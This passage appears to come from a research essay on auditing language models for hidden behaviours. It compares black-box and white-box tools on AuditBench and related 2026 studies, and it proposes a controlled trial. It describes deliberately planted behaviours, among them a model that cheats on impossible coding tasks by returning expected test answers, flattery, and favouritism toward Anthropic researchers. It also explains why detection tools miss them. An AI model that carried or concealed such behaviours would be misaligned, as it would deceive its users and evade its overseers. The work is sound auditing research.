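The groups are the same size, so the gains and losses nearly cancel, and the average over all 56 models is about the same as with chat alone. Steering the models towards honesty accounts for much of this, because it reduced success to 22.3%. The other four white-box tools average between 38% and 39%, slightly better than chat but still far below the best black-box tools. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any group.

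Results for individual behaviours could differ a lot from these averages. In the group where white-box tools helped, the agent found the scepticism about AI regulation in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with SAE features and 14 with an activation oracle, but in 15 with each of two helper tools. No white-box tool helped with the model that favours Anthropic researchers. With the helper tool that had the model write user messages, the agent found that behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on models with supervised fine-tuning, because some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic.

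These are corrected results. The researchers found that 11.2% of the KTO training examples contained a user's message where the model's answer should have been, so they retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments.

### Why useful evidence did not lead to the answer

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent, by checking whether its output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often did not improve the agent's results. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three reasons for it.

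The agent often underused its tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, it never tried it. When it could supply the first words of an answer, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway. A helper solves this by producing varied prompts automatically.

A tool could also distract the agent. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating these false confessions. After reading Petri's summaries, the agent questioned the model only about a third as often as it did with chat alone. Many of those questions tested ideas from the summaries that were irrelevant to the planted behaviours, such as self-preservation.

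The agent did not always form the right hypothesis, even from good evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. One of its SAE features was labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which is a strong clue to anyone who already knows about the cheating. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed it. The test without the agent is easier in this respect, because in one version the judge is given the true behaviour and only has to decide whether the output is evidence for it.

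If a company releases a feature dictionary, outsiders can get the same output as its staff, but they may not know which features to ignore or what to test next.

### What follows for access

Internal access gave this investigator no general advantage in finding a hidden behaviour. An outsider with a good way of generating prompts would have done better than someone with SAE features and a chat window. Having the weights can still matter, because two of the best tools require control over the raw text that goes into the model, so that the model can write the user's part or continue a text with no chat format. Anyone running an open-weight model has this control, but a company may not offer it for a closed model.

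The comparison between the best black-box and white-box tools is also somewhat uneven. The helper could write new prompts to follow up the agent's ideas, while the SAEs, logit lens and activation oracles returned results for 50 fixed prompts. White-box tools might have done better with equally varied prompts.

Finding a behaviour is a different task from explaining its mechanism. The agent succeeded if it guessed that a model flattered its users, and did not have to show which features caused the flattery. None of the tools built attribution graphs. The results therefore provide little evidence about the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the researchers mostly knew the behaviour and wanted to know how the model produced it.

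The agent also lacked many of the advantages a developer would have. It used Goodfire's general-purpose SAE, which was trained before the researchers altered the model. It had no access to the training data and no colleagues who knew the model. It saw features of the altered model only, without the before-and-after comparison that OpenAI made with GPT-4o.

### Tests with other models and investigators

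A more capable investigator might have made better use of the tools. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used three much stronger models as investigators (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and studied behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short function in 26 of 30 answers. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the errors to one in 30.

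The investigator had to predict whether a change like this would affect the behaviour. It did no better with SAE features, activation oracles or written descriptions of activations than with the conversation alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely a causal link between them. Haiku 4.5's limited ability therefore probably doesn't fully explain AuditBench's result. But Karvonen and colleagues allowed only tools that read activations, and suggest that causal questions may require access to weights or circuits.

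They also question how much looking inside a model helps with forming hypotheses. Given only a description of rhyming couplets, Claude Opus 4.5 listed planning ahead among its first three guesses in all ten attempts. This is weak evidence, because the model's training data may have included the Haiku study.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, found that weights can help even when feature dictionaries do not. The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon University, trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. The investigator saw ten decisions and had to predict others. This table gives its accuracy on models that had not been trained to explain themselves:

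| Information besides the ten decisions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.0% |
| SAE features | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% |

Relevance patching estimates how much each part of the input affects the output, and needs the weights but no dictionary. Zhong and colleagues also warn of an "elicitation confounder", where a white-box tool can seem useful even though ordinary questions would have revealed the same information. When they trained models to explain their rules truthfully, asking for the explanation gave 81.8% accuracy and relevance patching gave 79.4%.

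A further drawback of all planted behaviours is that the training method can affect how easily they are detected. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used several methods to plant the same behaviours at similar strength in small models, and found that how easily white-box tools revealed a behaviour depended heavily on the method. For instance, activation oracles identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in directly trained models, but only 16.3% in models that had learned it from another model's answers. AuditBench did not match the strength of its behaviours across training methods, so its one clear gain from white-box tools may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. *How to train your model organism* (2026) likewise finds a correlation between measures of a planted behaviour's realism and how easily auditors can detect it, though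 it does not show that one causes the other.

Access to a model's weights also lets researchers train it further, which AuditBench's agent could not do. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tried this on seven AuditBench versions of Qwen3 14B in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They added a small set of weights to each version and trained only some of them, on 200 examples of a behaviour related to the hidden one. When they trained 10% to 20% of the added weights, the AuditBench versions learned the related behaviour clearly more readily than the original Qwen3 did. However, the auditor must already suspect roughly what the hidden behaviour is, and the researchers have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

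### A trial of weights, dictionaries and training data

A decisive trial would give teams the same models and behaviours and measure how long each team takes to reach a causally tested explanation. The organisers would randomly assign teams to three groups. The first would get a model's weights, the second would also get ready-made feature dictionaries, and the third would get all of these plus the training data and checkpoints. Comparing the first two groups would show how much time the dictionaries save, and comparing the last two would show how much more the training data and checkpoints save.

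The model would have to be fully open, such as Olmo 3, although the organisers might first have to train transcoders for it. The behaviours should be naturally arising and unexplained. If the organisers also include planted behaviours, they should plant them in several ways and match their strength.

All teams would have similar experience, equal computing budgets and the same starting date. To finish, a team would have to predict how a specific intervention changes the model's output on new prompts. The organisers would run that intervention alongside random ones, without knowing which group the team belonged to. They would compare the share of behaviours each group had explained at the end of each month, counting unfinished attempts, because leaving those out would bring back the selection problem that affects published papers.

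The organisers would need to decide beforehand whether the first group may train its own dictionaries. If it may, the trial would measure the time saved by receiving a ready-made one, which a company considering a release would want to know. If it may not, the trial would measure the value of the dictionary method itself.

The number of attempts needed depends on how much the times vary. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

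$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, \sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

attempts, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the times and $\delta$ is the difference between the groups' average logarithms. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.7, which means that times typically vary by a factor of two in either direction. Detecting a halving of the time would then take 16 attempts per group, or 48 in all. Detecting a reduction of a quarter would take 93 per group. Both figures would rise if the same team made several attempts, because its results would tend to be similar.

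If each attempt occupied two people for a month, the smaller trial would take eight person-years and the larger one more than 46. AI agents would make the larger trial much cheaper, but it would then measure how much access helps agents, which may differ from how much it helps people. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier exercise in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective, so people can succeed at this kind of work.

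Even this trial would not measure the developer's whole advantage, because every team would be new to the model. Adding a fourth group of the model's own developers, with the same materials as the third group, would show how much their experience adds.
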